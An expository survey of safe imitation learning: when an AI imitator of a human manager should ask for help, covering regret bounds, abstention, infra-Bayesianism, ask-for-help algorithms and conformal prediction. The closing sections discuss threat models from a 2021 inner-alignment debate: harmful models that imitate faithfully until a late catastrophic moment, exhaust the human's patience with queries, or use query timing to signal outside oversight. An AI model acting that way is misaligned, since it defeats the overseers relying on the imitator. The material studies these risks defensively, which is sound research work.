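Reinforcement-learning algorithms often use KWIK learners to learn how the environment works. Szita and Szepesvári report that an efficient learner of the relaxed kind still produces an efficient reinforcement-learning algorithm. They also report that learning in the relaxed framework can be substantially slower than in the standard one, even for simple problems.

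Earlier answers can become less useful when the human is even slightly outside the model class. Suppose the learner assumes that a manager's discount is a linear function of order size. If she follows a line exactly, her discounts on orders of £1,000 and £1,100 determine the discount on every other order, so two queries are enough. If she only stays within £5 of the line, extending a line through those two answers to an order of £2,000 could give a prediction that is wrong by £100. To do better, the learner has to ask about larger orders too.

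### Competing with the best rule in the class

A regret guarantee compares the learner only with the best rule in its model class, so it doesn't require any rule in the class to be close to the human. *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) applies this kind of guarantee to a learner that incurs a loss of 1 for a mistake and a fixed loss $c$ for an abstention.

Each option, called an expert, consists of a rule for predicting and a rule for when to abstain. Their algorithm, EXP3-ABS, picks an expert at random in each round, favouring those that have done well so far. With $K$ experts and $T$ rounds, its expected loss exceeds that of the best expert by at most

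$$\sqrt{2(c^2+1)\,T\ln K}.$$

This holds for any inputs and any correct answers, even if the manager follows none of the rules or is inconsistent.

The designer can include an expert that always abstains. For the thousand requests, that makes 1,002 experts, and with $c = 0.2$ the regret is at most about 120. For the manager who objects to every even-numbered request, the best rule in the class makes 499 errors, but always abstaining has a loss of only 200. The algorithm's expected loss is therefore at most about 320, so it can do better than every rule in the class when all of them are bad.

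For the manager who objects to requests 200 and 700, the best rule makes one error. The bound allows a loss of 121, so it does not rule out the disastrous reply.

Cortes and colleagues also assume that the learner sees the correct answer when it predicts, but not when it abstains. Their examples include a voice assistant that asks a user to rephrase a question. An imitator sees the manager's answer only when it asks, so it can't run EXP3-ABS without modification.

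The designer can adapt the method by having the program ask at random about a share $\gamma$ of messages and giving each of those answers a weight of $1/\gamma$. The same kind of proof then bounds the regret by

$$\sqrt{\frac{2T\ln K}{\gamma}} + c\gamma T,$$

where the last term is the cost of the random questions. For a million messages, with the same experts and costs, the best share is about 4.4%. The bound is about 26,500, compared with about 3,800 for EXP3-ABS with its more generous feedback.

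Regret bounds are least useful when mistakes are much worse than queries. Suppose one mistake is as bad as 1,000 queries, so $c = 0.001$. Over a million messages, even the bound for EXP3-ABS allows regret equivalent to about 3,700 mistakes, or 3.7 million queries. Asking about every message would take only a million queries. Cortes and colleagues note that KWIK would correspond to an infinite loss for mistakes if the learner saw every answer. Their bound can't cover that case because it requires all losses to be between 0 and 1.

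Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015) use abstention to match the best rule on each individual prediction. Their learner finds the rule with the fewest errors on a random sample of labelled examples. With high probability, the best rule overall makes almost as few errors on that sample. The learner can therefore abstain wherever rules with similarly low error disagree, and otherwise predict what the best rule would. This protects the manager only as well as the best rule would, and it requires the sample to be representative of later mail.

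According to Cohen and colleagues, the 2011 analysis of DAgger, an imitation learning algorithm, doesn't require the true human to be in the model class. It reduces imitation to online learning with low regret. However, it assumes that the learner can restart identical copies of the environment and that the harm from any mistake is limited. Neither assumption holds for the manager's mail.

### Models that leave some behaviour open

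Another approach replaces each exact model with a set of possibilities. For example, a designer may be unable to specify the probability that the manager will approve a routine request, but may be confident that it is always between 0.9 and 1. This is the idea behind infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy's proposed theory of learning without an exact model of the world.

In Appel and Kosoy's framework, a model $M$ assigns to each action $a$ a convex set $M(a)$ of probability distributions over what the learner will observe. Convex means that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. In each round, the environment may pick any distribution from the set, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. A model is true if the environment always picks from that model's sets, so several models can be true at once.

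The value of an action under a model, $f^M(a)$, is the lowest expected reward that any distribution in $M(a)$ gives. Appel and Kosoy compare the learner with the best of these worst-case values:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(M,T) = \max_{\theta \text{ consistent with } M}\left(T\max_a f^M(a) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\sum_{t=1}^T r_t\right]\right),$$

where $\theta$ is the environment and $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$.

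For example, suppose the program earns 1 for a decision the manager agrees with, 0 for one she disagrees with, and 0.8 for asking her. If her probability of approving a request is between 0.9 and 1, granting it earns at least 0.9 on average, so granting is the best action. She may approve 91% of requests on a bad day and 99% on a good one, and her mood may depend on the program's earlier replies. No fixed probability describes her, but a model that assumes only that the probability stays in this range is still correct. A learner with low regret earns an average of close to 0.9 or more per request.

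A wider range covers more managers but guarantees less. If the range is 0.4 to 0.6, granting and refusing are each worth 0.4 in the worst case, so asking is best. With the range from 0 to 1, which covers every possible manager, asking is always best and guarantees a reward of 0.8.

The choice of range also affects what the learner can discover, because in this framework evidence counts against a model only if the observed distribution lies outside the model's set. The human's answers can show that a narrow range is wrong but can never contradict the range from 0 to 1.

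Appel and Kosoy bound the regret for problems with $T$ separate episodes. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, the bound is of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. A hundred times as many episodes reduces the bound on the average regret per episode by a factor of ten, compared with less than five under the previous best bound, which grew as $T^{2/3}$.

The algorithm updates its estimate of the environment using a method that imitates a prediction market, then chooses actions that either earn a high reward or help tell the models apart. Appel and Kosoy don't offer an efficient way to compute this, and they leave open whether any efficient algorithm can achieve regret that grows as $\sqrt T$.

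The worst-case comparison also makes the guarantee weaker than an ordinary regret bound. Comparing the learner with the best action in hindsight could make the regret grow exponentially with the length of an episode. The worst-case comparison avoids this, but the learner may earn much less than it could have with the real manager.

The results concern a learner that can calculate each reward from what it observes. An imitator that replies on its own doesn't find out whether the manager would have agreed, so the bounds don't directly cover it unless it learns of its mistakes from later complaints or other signals. In the 2021 discussion with Cohen, before these bounds existed, Christiano was "fairly uncertain" whether infra-Bayesianism would solve the problem of misspecified classes for imitators.

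### Enlarging the class

The most direct fix is to add models until the manager is in the class, or close to a member. This works well for yes-or-no answers with a fixed probability. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, explain that a Bayesian who keeps tossing a biased coin will learn its true bias if and only if the prior gives some weight to every interval around that bias.

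In the example with the 1/3 and 2/3 models, the designer could instead include 99 equally weighted models, with probabilities 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99. If the manager's probability is between 0.01 and 0.99, some model is within 0.005 of it, rather than 1/6.

The imitator needs many more answers to tell such similar models apart. If the manager says yes 51% of the time, the imitator needs about 69,000 answers to reduce the odds of the 50% model to one in a million. If her probability is 50.5%, exactly halfway between two models, the odds again follow a fair random walk, and the imitator needs about 480,000 answers on average to drop one of them. By that stage the burden on her is light, because the imitator queries her on only one message in a hundred when the two models differ by 0.01.

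Closeness may not be enough if there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Diaconis and Freedman describe a prior that Freedman constructed in 1963 for an unknown distribution over the positive integers. It gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of the true distribution, yet the posterior converges to a different distribution as more data arrive. This can't happen if the truth has positive prior weight, because the $\ln(1/w)$ bound on prediction error then applies. So when replies are free text of any length, a class with models arbitrarily close to the manager may not offer the same protection as one that contains her.

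For definite answers, a designer can add exceptions to the existing rules. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* studies a human who follows some rule in the class except on at most $l$ inputs. The learner enlarges the class to include every such combination of a rule and its exceptions, then runs the usual algorithm. The manager who objects to requests 200 and 700 follows the rule for request 200 with one exception, so $l = 1$ is enough to include her.

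The paper shows that with unlimited inputs, a learner that abstains only a finite number of times must make at least $l$ mistakes for some finite classes. One example is the earlier manager who approves all but at most $l$ of infinitely many requests, when the class contains only the rule that every request is safe. For some infinite classes, the minimum is $l+d$, where $d$ is the number of mistakes an adversary could force on the best deterministic learner if there were no exceptions and the learner could not abstain.

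The learner in these results makes at most one mistake on each exception because it sees every correct answer. But an imitator that has stopped asking the human can repeat the same mistake whenever the request recurs.

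## Can an imitator be safe without a prior over humans?

A Bayesian imitator can fail if the designer gave the manager too little prior weight, and it has no guarantee if she is missing from the model class. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut et al., 2024) uses no prior. Its learner decides when to ask by measuring how closely a new message resembles earlier ones that the manager answered.

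### The chance of getting through the year

On each round $t$, the learner receives an input $x_t$ and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, whose action then takes effect. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that round, provided that none has happened before. A catastrophe is any harm that nobody can repair, such as losing the firm's largest client. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of getting through the whole run. If the mentor follows the policy $\pi^m$, the regret is the gap between her probability and the learner's on the same inputs:

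$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

If the manager would have a 95% chance of keeping the client all year and the program has a 93% chance, the regret is 0.02. The version Plaut and colleagues presented at a 2025 conference compares the logarithms of the two products instead.

The product makes this goal much stricter than a low average. A program with a 0.01% chance of disaster on each message has a 63% chance of causing at least one over 10,000 messages. Ordinary regret bounds only require the average regret per round to approach zero, whereas here the total has to approach zero as the planned run gets longer, although risk still accumulates within a single run.

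The learner never observes a payoff, so it can learn only from the manager's answers. The manager needn't be perfect, because the guarantee only compares the learner with her. But she must always give the same reply to the same message, whereas Cohen and colleagues allow replies that are random and depend on the whole history.

To use her answer to one message on another, the learner needs an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Each input is a point in a space with $n$ dimensions, and for some number $L$, any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ satisfy

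$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

The second payoff is for answering message $x$ with the reply the manager would give to $x'$. If the messages are 0.01 apart and $L = 1$, using that reply changes the chance of disaster by at most one percentage point.

### Why a learner that rarely asks can still fail

Local generalization isn't enough by itself to guarantee safety. The 2024 paper proves that if the share of inputs on which a learner asks for help falls to zero as the run gets longer, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the manager would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the inputs are drawn at random and the learner knows $L$ and all the inputs in advance.

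The proof uses inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and two possible actions:

1. Divide the range into $f$ equal sections.
2. Flip a coin for each section to decide which action is right there. The right action is always safe.
3. Make the wrong action harmless at the edges of the section and most dangerous in the middle, where the chance of catastrophe is $L/(2f)$.

The risk changes gradually enough to satisfy local generalization. Since the wrong action is harmless at the edges of each section, the right action can switch from one section to the next, and the imitator learns nothing about the other sections from a query in one.

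Suppose $L = 1$ and the learner asks 1,000 times in a million rounds. With about 31,600 sections, it never asks in at least 30,600 of them. It has to guess in those sections and is wrong about half the time, so it takes about 484,000 wrong actions. The average wrong action has a 1 in 126,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, so together they give a 98% chance of catastrophe.

The proof uses a number of sections between the number of queries and the number of rounds. With only 1,000 sections, the learner could ask once in each, but with a million, wrong actions would be so mild that even a learner that was always wrong would have about a 78% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

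### An algorithm that asks about unfamiliar messages

The construction needs a class of managers that includes every pattern of right actions over any number of sections. The positive theorem assumes one of two limits on the class, and either limit rules this out.

In the first, the inputs can be anything, but the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner that sees every answer. In the second, the class only needs a finite VC dimension, but the inputs must be smoothed. The adversary picks a probability distribution for each input, and that distribution can't give any set of inputs more than $1/\sigma$ times its probability under a fixed baseline.

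If spending limits can be any real number, only the VC dimension is finite, because an adversary can always pick an invoice inside the range that is still uncertain. Smoothing makes it harder to land in that range. With $\sigma = 0.01$, an adversary can hit a range whose baseline probability is one in a million at most once in 10,000 attempts, on average.

The algorithm works as follows for two possible replies:

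1. It replaces the class with a finite set of policies that approximates it, and gives each policy the same weight.
2. On each message, it asks the manager with a small fixed probability. It then reduces the weight of every policy that would have replied differently.
3. If it didn't ask, it picks a policy at random in proportion to the weights and looks at the reply which that policy proposes.
4. It searches a record of unfamiliar messages it has asked about for those to which the manager gave this same reply. If the nearest is further away than a set threshold, it asks her, uses her answer and adds it to the record. Otherwise it sends the proposed reply.

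Steps 2 and 3 are a version of Hedge, a standard online learning algorithm, and limit the number of wrong replies, while step 4 limits the harm from each one. If the program proposes to pay an invoice, and the manager paid a recorded invoice at distance $r$, then paying is at most $Lr$ riskier than what she would do.

For example, suppose a single number between 0 and 1 describes each message, $L = 1$, and the Littlestone dimension is 1. For a million messages, the algorithm sets the threshold at 0.0001 and asks for help with a random one in ten messages. The proof then allows about 3,000 wrong proposals, each adding at most 0.0001 to the risk, for a total of at most about 0.3. For a billion messages, it allows about 43,000 wrong proposals, but each adds at most 0.000001, so the total falls to about 0.04. The random requests also fall to about one message in 32. In both cases, the algorithm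 also asks for help with unfamiliar messages.

In general, with dimension $d$ for the class and a largest distance $D$ between inputs, the bounds with smoothed inputs are of order

$$\frac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T \quad\text{for regret},\qquad T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\log T+D^n\right)\quad\text{for queries}.$$

In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues change the settings so that the learner asks less often, with slightly higher regret. The regret shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, and the number of queries grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. The table shows only these powers of $T$.

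| Dimensions of the input | Regret factor, a million messages | Query factor, a million messages | Messages needed for a query factor of one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 32,000 | $10^4$ |
| 10 | 0.53 | 530,000 | $10^{22}$ |
| 100 | 0.93 | 930,000 | $10^{202}$ |

The bounds are this weak because the learner may need to ask about messages in every part of the space, and the number of small regions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A useful description of an email probably needs more than ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of queries.

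### What replaces the prior

The guarantee is worst-case in the sense used here, because one bound covers every manager in the class. The equal weights in step 1 look like a uniform prior, but the guarantee doesn't average over them. The bound also holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization with the given $L$, because the learner never sees payoffs and so behaves the same way under all of them.

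The designer still needs to know a class of policies that contains the manager's policy. She also needs a measure of distance between messages for which local generalization holds.

Local generalization also lets the algorithm avoid Christiano's lower bound of about $1/w$ queries. In his example, a single wrong reply is catastrophic, however ordinary the request looks. Under local generalization, a dangerous request must differ noticeably from the safe ones. If the thousand requests are far apart, the learner asks about every one, as the cautious learner does. If they are close together, it can skip most of them, but only because, under the assumption, granting the wrong one does little harm.

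Without local generalization, any departure from the manager's reply could be fatal, so the learner would have to avoid every mistake. According to Plaut and colleagues, no learner in that case can avoid catastrophe with a sublinear number of queries, even if the VC dimension is finite and the inputs are smoothed.

If the manager isn't in the class, the limit on the harm from a single reply still holds, because it depends only on her recorded answers and local generalization. In the earlier example, the KWIK learner granted request 700 because only one rule in its class fit her answers, whereas this learner would ask about that request if it looked different enough from the ones she had approved. But the limits on the total number of wrong replies and queries no longer apply.

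The algorithm can run without a value for $L$, but the designer needs that value to calculate the bound on the risk. The Bayesian imitator has a similar problem, because nobody knows the true model's prior weight $w$.

### Two similar invoices that need opposite replies

Suppose a supplier sends an invoice, and the manager pays it. The next day a fraudster sends an almost identical invoice from an address with one letter changed. The two messages are 0.01 apart, but the manager would refuse the second, and paying it would ruin the firm.

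Local generalization allows similar messages to need opposite replies, but it limits how much harm the wrong reply can do. Here the chance that a reply causes catastrophe rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.01, so $L$ must be at least 100. The regret bound is then 100 times higher than with $L = 1$. Ignoring logarithms, the run has to be $100^{2n+2}$ times longer to bring the bound back down, which is a factor of $10^8$ in one dimension and $10^{44}$ in ten.

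The algorithm's behaviour depends on its threshold, which is $T^{-1/(n+1)}$ in the 2025 version. In one dimension with a million messages, the threshold is 0.001, so the fraudulent invoice counts as unfamiliar and the program asks before paying it. In ten dimensions, the threshold is about 0.28. The genuine invoice is close enough to the fraudulent one that the program pays without asking if the chosen policy proposes paying. In ten dimensions, the threshold falls below 0.01 only for runs longer than $10^{22}$ messages.

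If inputs that are arbitrarily close together can differ catastrophically, no finite $L$ is large enough and the theorem doesn't apply. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the risk of cancer rises abruptly once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm. They argue that a good encoding would place a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot far apart. The learner needs only the distance from each new input to the nearest relevant one, not the encoding itself.

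This is a reasonable answer for X-rays, where doctors may already know which differences matter. For the invoices, the distance measure must already treat one changed letter in an address as important and one changed letter in a greeting as trivial. The designer avoids assigning probabilities to managers, but she must still decide in advance which differences between messages could be dangerous.

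Existing methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs can't always identify when an agent should ask for help. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes tests from 2026 with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin is always at the right-hand end, and the agent collects it about 95% of the time. When the researchers move the coin, the agent runs past it to the right-hand wall. They let the agent hand control to a mentor and compared rules for when to do so. Two established kinds of detector did no better than asking at random at the start of each level. A simple rule that asked when the agent's most likely action had a low probability did better, but all the methods had moderate success at best.

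### When one reply changes all the later mail

The regret in the 2024 paper compares the learner with the manager on the messages the learner received, so it has the problem described earlier, where a program that drives a client away is judged only on the mail that remains. The 2025 paper instead compares two histories that start from the same situation, one produced by the learner and one by the manager. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and nothing resets.

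Local generalization now has to hold for consequences as well. If the program reuses the manager's reply to a similar message, the probabilities of what happens next can change by at most $L$ times the distance between the messages.

The main step is to choose a payoff function that describes these consequences. For any set of situations, such as those in which the client is still with the firm, the payoff can be the probability that the run ends in that set. The earlier guarantee holds for all such payoffs at once, so the learner reaches each set almost as often as the manager would. If the total extra risk in the earlier model is at most $R$, the learner loses at most $(T+1)R$ in total reward.

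Multiplying by $T$ turns a total that shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ into a loss that grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, so the loss per step still approaches zero. For a million steps, this power of $T$ is about 3% of the maximum reward in one dimension and 53% in ten. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first proof that an agent in an infinite environment with irreversible errors can learn to do almost as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often. They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use because it needs perfect distances and a lot of computation.

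### When there is nobody to ask

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor. Plaut describes the result in his research agenda, which dates the paper 2026. The agent already has a policy that works in familiar situations. At each step it either follows this policy or takes a safe action with a reward of zero, such as leaving a message unsent. If it follows the policy, it sees the reward, which could be arbitrarily bad in an unfamiliar situation.

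The agent divides situations into small regions and tries the policy only in regions close enough to what it knows. It always takes the safe action in the rest. It stops using the policy in a region once the evidence shows that rewards there are negative. The radius within which it experiments grows with the planned length of the run.

The regret is sublinear, but the proof requires situations to be independent draws from one distribution and rewards to change gradually with distance. The agent also learns from its own bad outcomes, so it isn't suited to cases where the first bad outcome is fatal.

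Some language models can already decide when to abandon a task, though without a proven safety guarantee. Plaut reports tests in which researchers told 12 models when to quit and ran each on 144 simulated tasks. Average safety scores rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by 0.03. The researchers didn't test telling the models to be careful without giving them the option to quit, so part of the safety gain may come from the general reminder to be careful.

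### Strange messages mixed into ordinary mail

The earlier results on corrupted inputs build on a model from *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023). An adversary can insert any number of inputs among ordinary ones from a fixed distribution, and the learner doesn't know which were inserted. Abstaining on an inserted input carries no penalty, but a mistake on one still counts. The model needs no prior over humans, but it still assumes realizability, meaning that a rule in a known class determines every correct answer.

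If the learner has access to the distribution of ordinary inputs, it can estimate how often they will fall where it is still uncertain. Suppose the manager's spending limit lies somewhere between the largest invoice she has approved and the smallest she has refused. While many ordinary invoices fall in this gap, the learner guesses, and each mistake narrows the gap. Once ordinary invoices almost never fall there, the learner abstains on any invoice in the gap, which causes few unnecessary abstentions.

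For a class with VC dimension $d$, Goel and colleagues bound the total of mistakes and unnecessary abstentions at order $d^2\log T$. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* lowers the bound on mistakes to order $d\log T$. An imitator learning a spending limit from a million invoices would make at most 48 mistakes and an average of at most two unnecessary abstentions under this result.

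The guarantee is much weaker when the learner doesn't know the distribution. The newer paper gives a learner that makes on the order of $\sqrt{dT}$ mistakes and as many unnecessary abstentions, or about 1,000 of each for the spending limit, ignoring constants. This improves on the $T^{3/4}$ bound described earlier and matches the lower bound. The result applies when the adversary chooses the inserted inputs in advance. For an adversary that reacts to the learner, the paper has similar bounds only for some classes.

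An imitator can't use these learners directly, because they rely on finding out when a guess was wrong. The newer paper also covers a case with less feedback, but there the learner sees the answer only after guessing, whereas an imitator sees it only after abstaining. One of the 48 mistakes could also be serious enough to lose the client.

### Sets of plausible replies

Researchers who work on robots and language models often use conformal prediction, which needs neither a prior nor a class of possible humans. It turns any model's scores into a set of plausible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Robots that ask for help* (2023, cited in *ConformalNL2LTL*, 2025) applied it to robots that plan with language models.

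For the manager's mail, with a permitted miss rate of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it could work like this:

1. Collect 99 messages along with the manager's replies.
2. For each message, compute a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the language model gave to her actual reply.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. For a new message, list every reply to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.2.
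5. If the list contains exactly one reply, send it. Otherwise ask the manager.

Suppose the old messages and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Then the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so with a probability of at least 90% it is among the lowest 90 and her reply is on the list. This holds however bad the language model is, but a poor model produces longer lists and more queries.

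The method doesn't need the model's probabilities to be accurate in absolute terms. This is useful because, according to Plaut, tests of 15 language models found that those tuned for chat are poorly calibrated, although answers with higher probabilities still tend to be correct more often.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a robot whose vision-language model judges which action fits the user's instruction. The paper's score penalizes the model for leaving out any suitable option, so the robot asks about all the plausible meanings of an ambiguous instruction. The guarantee requires independent calibration examples from the same distribution as the robot's later tasks.

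Conformal prediction limits misses but not queries. *CoFineLLM* (2025) warns that the share of steps that need the user's help can become "prohibitively high", because developers train the language models without regard to uncertainty and add the calibration afterwards. It includes calibration in training to make the lists shorter, and reports significantly lower help rates than existing methods. The basic procedure also keeps the cutoff fixed after calibration, so nothing makes the program ask less as it gains experience.

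The permitted misses can all fall on the same kind of message. If 5% of the mail concerns legal disputes and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the program could mishandle every legal message and still meet its target. If a company calibrates the program on pooled mail from 100 managers who each receive the same amount, the program could get everything wrong for five of them. The guarantee averages over real messages instead of a designer's prior, but it still may not protect an unusual person.

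A stricter target needs more calibration data. With fewer than $1/\varepsilon - 1$ examples, the list has to include every possible reply, so the program always asks. For a miss rate of one in a million, the manager would have to answer 999,999 messages before the program could reply to any without asking.

Exchangeability also fails once the program's own replies affect the incoming mail. If the program annoys clients in a way the manager never did, their complaints may look unlike anything in the calibration set, and the 90% guarantee no longer applies to them.

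## Which guarantee should a safety argument rest on?

Before the mail program answers its first message, its designer has to argue that it will be safe for this manager. The argument could rest on a bound that covers every manager in the model class or on one that uses a prior. Researchers debated this choice in 2021 in the comments on two posts, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* and Abram Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*. Inner alignment means making sure that a trained model doesn't pursue goals of its own, so both discussions are mostly about harmful models that imitate the human well until a mistake would do the most damage.

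### Arguments for a worst-case bound

A program that works well for other people doesn't help the manager if it fails for her. Demski makes a similar point in the comments on *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*. Every average depends on some distribution, so a learner can do well on average and still be catastrophic in the real world. Adam Shimi, another commenter, compares this with the study of algorithms' running times. Theorists can prove results about the average case, but they struggle to find a distribution that matches the problems people actually have, so they tend to fall back on the worst case.

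Errors may also come at the worst possible time. If a program makes one random mistake in a million messages, the mistake will probably affect something minor. But a fraudster who knows the program's weakness will send the message that exploits it, and a harmful model could make its mistake on the firm's largest payment. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* concludes that a prior can be nearly ideal for making predictions and still be unsafe for making decisions, because a low error rate does not determine which errors occur.

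Christiano also wants a strict bound because he is interested in HCH, a proposal in which a person answers hard questions with the help of many copies of an imitator of that person. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, he says that for HCH, a bound of $1+\epsilon$ times the human's own risk of catastrophe may need an $\epsilon$ as small as $1/N$, where $N$ measures the size of the system. If each of 1,000 copies can raise the risk by 1%, the combined factor can reach $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. If each can raise it by 0.1%, the factor stays below 2.72. He expects the number of queries to grow at least as fast as $1/\epsilon$, and Cohen doubts that any method can do better.

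A guarantee that holds on average over a prior would be particularly weak here, because all the copies imitate the same person. If the prior gives that person too little weight, every copy can fail in the same way at the same time.

### Arguments for using a prior

The main practical objection to worst-case bounds is the number of queries. A program that may have to ask about 999,999 invoices to learn one spending limit is of little use, and the manager might replace it with a less cautious program.

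A worst-case bound can also be weaker than its name suggests. If the model class contains only one rule, a learner can guarantee no errors and no queries for every manager in the class, but the guarantee doesn't cover a manager who follows any other rule. Leaving her out of the class has the same effect as giving her a prior weight of zero. A designer who uses a worst-case bound therefore still has to judge which managers are possible, though not how probable each one is.

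The designer also can't avoid this judgement by including everyone, because the cautious learner then asks about every request. To infer anything about a message the manager hasn't answered, a learner has to assume something about how it relates to the messages she has answered. Plaut and colleagues express this assumption with a measure of distance instead of a prior.

In a summary of research plans posted under *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Kosoy expects some version of the consensus algorithm, which acts only when several models agree, to control harmful models if the prior is good enough. Finding such a prior is a separate research problem. Kosoy considers a trade-off between safety and capability inevitable, and would set it according to outside dangers, such as competing unsafe AI systems. The resulting system would be used only to help design a better one, never for tasks like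 driving cars. Frequent queries are easier to accept in this role because researchers can plan their work around answering them.

Christiano is less willing to rely on finding the right prior. He would rather have a learner that can keep up with any harmful model it considers, so that the learner would also detect any flaw in the prior that the model detected. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, he says that a learner without this ability would probably be in trouble for other reasons too.

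Richard Ngo raises a different objection to the demand for worst-case protection. He argues that being unable to rule out harmful models is not enough reason to prioritize them, and that there must also be a plausible case that they will arise. Demski agrees that he overstated his position, but he thinks it is enough to argue broadly that the training process searches over such models and that they would score well in training.

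### Protecting every manager while averaging the queries

An unnecessary query usually takes a minute of the manager's time, whereas failing to ask may lose the firm a client forever. This suggests that the error bound should hold for every manager in the class, but the query bound may be an average over the prior.

A wrong estimate of the average number of queries is also easier to notice than a wrong estimate of the error rate, because the manager will complain if asked too many questions.

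How much the mixed standard helps depends on the class. In the example of the thousand requests, the rule with weight 0.99 makes every request safe, and each of the other 1,000 rules makes one request unsafe. The table compares this class with one in which the rule with weight 0.99 makes every request unsafe and the other rules stay the same. The cautious learner never errs with any manager in either class.

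| Probable rule | Queries to the probable manager | Most queries to any manager | Average over the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request is safe | 1,000 | 1,000 | 995 |
| Every request is unsafe | 2 | 999 | 7 |

In the second class, the probable manager refuses the first request, which leaves only her rule and one rare rule. Her second answer eliminates the rare rule. A designer who quoted only the worst case would report 999 queries, although the prior gives 99% probability to a manager who has to answer two. In the first class, the average number of queries is almost as high as the worst case.

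The designer can estimate the average number of queries by running the program with simulated managers drawn from the prior. A similar test would be a poor check on errors, because a sample of 1,000 simulated managers has only about a 1% chance of including a particular manager with prior weight 0.00001.

The Bayesian imitator of Cohen and colleagues can meet the first half of this standard for part of its class. Its chance of ever dropping the true model is at most $\alpha/w$, where $w$ is that model's prior weight. If the designer sets $\alpha = 10^{-8}$ and accepts a 1% chance of dropping the true model, that limit holds separately for each manager with a prior weight of at least one in a million.

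A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case for the mail program could state this limit and the average number of queries from simulations. It would also have to argue that the real manager's weight is at least one in a million, which the theorem can't show.

### When asking is itself a risk

The mixed standard assumes that extra queries do no harm, but a manager who gets too many may stop reading them carefully or switch them off.

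Suppose that in the second class, every manager switches off the questions after the first 100, and the program then handles the remaining requests alone. It will grant each one, because all but one of the surviving rules allow it. It therefore errs with the 900 managers whose single unsafe request comes after the hundredth, who have a total weight of 0.9%. The learner was supposed to make no errors with any manager, but its error guarantee now holds only on average over the prior.

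The program could keep the guarantee by leaving the remaining messages unanswered, if that is safe. If it isn't, an average is no longer enough, and the designer needs a query limit that every manager in the class will tolerate.

Careless answers are also a problem because the theorems treat every reply from the manager as correct. If she is tired and approves request 700 without reading it, the program has made no error by this measure. Her approval also eliminates the rule she really follows, and under every remaining rule, request 700 is safe. If the request comes back the next week, the program grants it without asking her.

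A harmful model might also control when the human has to answer, because it can cause a query by disagreeing with the other models. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* treats this as the most serious flaw of the consensus algorithm. Its example is a self-driving car that asks for help during a difficult manoeuvre to avoid a crash.

Cohen answers that bad timing makes no difference to an imitator. If the human would crash after taking over at that moment, an accurate model of her predicts the same bad action, so the imitator would crash without asking. He suggests warning her a few seconds before a possible query so she can start acting as if she were driving. A small team in driving simulators could cover many cars this way. False alarms would increase the number of queries, but he considers this manageable.

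His answer shows that the car would do no worse than a driver who had only a few seconds to prepare. But passengers may want it to drive as well as someone who had been paying attention all along, and Demski points out that to set this standard, the human might have to act as if she were driving forever. A harmful model could copy her perfectly until one late moment. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* notes that for computer programs up to a given length, the longest possible wait for such a moment grows faster than any computable function of that length. The human therefore can't assume that the questions have ended.

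Demski also worries that a harmful model could use the timing of a query to send a message to the outside world. Cohen replies that the model can do this only once, because the human's answer then eliminates it. Choosing one step out of about a million conveys at most 20 bits, which he doesn't think is dangerous. He adds in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* that under worst-case thinking, a 20-bit channel counts as just as unsafe as an unlimited one. He accepts worst-case thinking as a way to choose research projects but objects to using it as an estimate of what will happen.

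In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano imagines a billion capable harmful models using up the patience of a human who will answer at most a billion queries. He argues that the models can do at least as much damage as the billionth-best opportunity allows, since otherwise one of them could have used a better opportunity. Cohen replies that the imitator doesn't have to guess which moments are dangerous, because any model that deviates triggers a query. The models could succeed only if the operators eventually got tired and quietly raised $\alpha$. But each query eliminates the model that caused it, so no model benefits itself by deviating first.

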